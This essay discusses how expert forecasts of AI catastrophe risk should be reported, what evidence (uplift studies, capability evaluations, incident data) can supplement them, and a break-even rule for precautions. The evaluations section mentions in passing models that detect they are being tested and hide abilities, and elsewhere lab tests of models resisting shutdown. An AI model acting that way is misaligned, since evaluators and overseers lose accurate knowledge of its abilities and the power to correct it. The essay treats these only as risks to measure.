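They should start with the full distribution of answers. A median of 5% could come from a group in which nearly everyone says about 5%, or from one split between people who say almost zero and people who say 30%, with a few in the middle. A government might reasonably ignore small differences around 5%, but it should want to know why nearly half of a profession sees a 30% chance of disaster. Wide disagreement also suggests inaccuracy. AI Impacts acknowledges that its respondents' predictions differ so much that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average.

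The number of respondents means little without the response rate. AI Impacts compares its 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate, with one by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger but had a response rate of only 4%. The organisers of the larger survey also apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Survey organisers should therefore report how many people they invited, how they chose them, how many responded, and how many responses they excluded and why.

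Readers also need the exact wording of each question. ESPAI's best-known question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but people can easily shorten the result to "risk of extinction". AI Impacts warns that this can mislead, because some respondents mentioned other dangers in their comments and may have put little of their probability on extinction itself. If the organisers asked a question in several ways, as ESPAI did with tasks and occupations, they should give every result equal prominence.

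Survey organizers should also publish how accurately the same group forecast questions that have since resolved, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for XPT in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Even finding that superforecasters and domain experts were equally accurate is useful when their risk estimates differ so much.

Scores depend on decisions about what happened, which can be wrong, so organisers should keep cancelled and disputed questions on the record. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this, and shows the experts' uncorrected medians beside the corrected ones. One of its questions was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign soon after leaving the service. Metaculus forecasters gave this a 7% chance in the summer of 2026, until two AI forecasting systems pointed out that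 a former vice admiral had already done it in January. The forecasters had missed a piece of news, so the 7% is little evidence of how well they judge the future, but a reader who saw only the score wouldn't know that.

Organisers should store each person's forecasts, with dates, for as long as the questions run. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of which could not be scored until 2022. If the researchers had kept only the averages, they could not have found out who had been right or tried ways of weighting people devised since 1988. Experts may be more candid if the public can't see their names, and organisers can keep the names private while still linking each person's responses. Bright Line Watch has an outside company manage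 its invitations to protect the experts' anonymity, but it can still tell how many of its surveys each person has completed.

### Evidence that can take a trial's place

In their study of oncologists, Benjamin and colleagues concluded that pooled expert opinion is no substitute for randomized trials. They were also wary of using it to decide which treatments to test or what guidelines should recommend. This advice is practical in medicine because a funder who distrusts the experts can pay for a trial.

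An uplift study is the closest thing to a trial of AI's dangers. Researchers recruit volunteers, let a random half use an AI model, and measure how much better that half does at a task, such as a harmless version of a step in making a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues expect these studies to become more important. As attackers use AI more widely, researchers will find it harder to tell what the attackers could have done without it, and recruiting volunteers may be the only way to find out. An uplift study should count for far more than any number of opinions about the same step, but it can't show how many people would attempt an attack or whether the police would stop them.

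Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, are cheaper and more common. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe considered them most useful for showing whether an ability exists. They are poor evidence of how often anyone would use that ability or how much harm would follow. They can also miss abilities if the model detects that it is being tested, and developers may not report everything they find.

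Incident data measure harm more directly because they record what has happened, but it is hard to know what AI contributed. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's role even when other sources confirm it, and estimates of the damage from one incident can vary widely. The number of recorded incidents may also rise only because people have become better at reporting them.

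Risk modellers try to join these pieces together. They might multiply the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it does, using data where they exist and expert estimates where they don't. This leaves experts less to guess but adds a new source of error. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack works about 3% of the time. If they all succeed or fail together, it works half the time. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence without good reason.

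None of this can replace a trial for the questions with the highest stakes. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model resists being shut down, but nobody can run the world with and without advanced AI and compare the outcomes. Data on cybercrime or from lab experiments can reasonably change beliefs about the risk of extinction, but by how much is again a matter of judgement.

### Whether to use forecasts that nobody can check

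AI Impacts gives two reasons for surveying researchers even though their forecasts may be unreliable. First, the survey showed that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People had often said that nobody in the field did, which would be very reassuring if it were true. Second, policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that rushes a technology or regulates it carefully is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, whether or not it writes the numbers down. AI Impacts argues that a large group of fairly well-informed people will often guess better than whoever is making the decision.

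The first reason is stronger because it doesn't require the forecasts to be accurate. If many researchers put the risk at 5% or more, many of them are worried, even if the true risk is a tenth of that.

The second reason is half right. People who ignore the experts still have to guess when they make a decision, and some rules already require an estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls for developers to estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, without defining what those are. If someone has to guess, publishing the guess at least lets other people criticise it and, if that becomes possible, score it.

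But it doesn't follow that the experts' guesses are better than the officials'. The oncologists' pooled forecasts did no better than assigning 50% to every question, and nobody has scored officials on the same questions, so AI Impacts lacks the comparison it needs. A confident survey result could even do harm if it discouraged someone from funding an uplift study that would have given a better answer.

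AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. The cancer researchers recommend something similar. If a study can answer the question, policymakers should commission it and use expert opinion only until the results arrive. If no study can, they should use the experts' estimates but avoid policies that make sense only if one particular estimate is correct.

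### A decision that works from 0.4% to 25%

The median estimates of catastrophic risk from superforecasters, AI researchers and AI safety leaders run from about 0.4% to 25%. Policymakers don't always have to choose between them. A precaution is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of catastrophe without the precaution, r is the share of that risk it removes, L is the loss in a catastrophe and C is the cost. The precaution breaks even when p equals C / (r × L), so officials only need to know whether the risk is above or below that figure.

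In an invented example, a government values the loss at $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. It is considering three precautions and believes each would remove a tenth of the risk.

| Precaution | Cost | Break-even risk | Worth it at 0.4%? | At 5%? | At 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of the largest AI developers | $5 billion | 0.05% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
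| A one-year delay for the most advanced models | $300 billion | 3% | No | Yes | Yes |
| A long ban on advanced AI | $5 trillion | 50% | No | No | No |

The superforecasters and the safety leaders could argue for years about the size of the risk and still agree to inspect the developers and reject the ban. Only the delay depends on who is right. (The costs should include benefits that people would lose, such as medicines that arrive later.)

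The range covers only the medians of three groups, so it is not a guarantee. Some XPT participants put the risk of extinction from AI below one in a million, and they would reject the inspections too. Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than losing a year's output might accept the ban. If L were $1,000 trillion, the ban's break-even risk would fall to 5%.

The result also depends on r, the share of the risk that a precaution removes. If inspections removed only a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, their break-even risk would rise from 0.05% to 5%, and the groups would disagree about inspections as well. But r is sometimes easier to study than p. Nobody can run a trial to measure the chance of extinction, but the government could send inspectors to a few developers first, hide some known safety problems there, and count how many the inspectors find.
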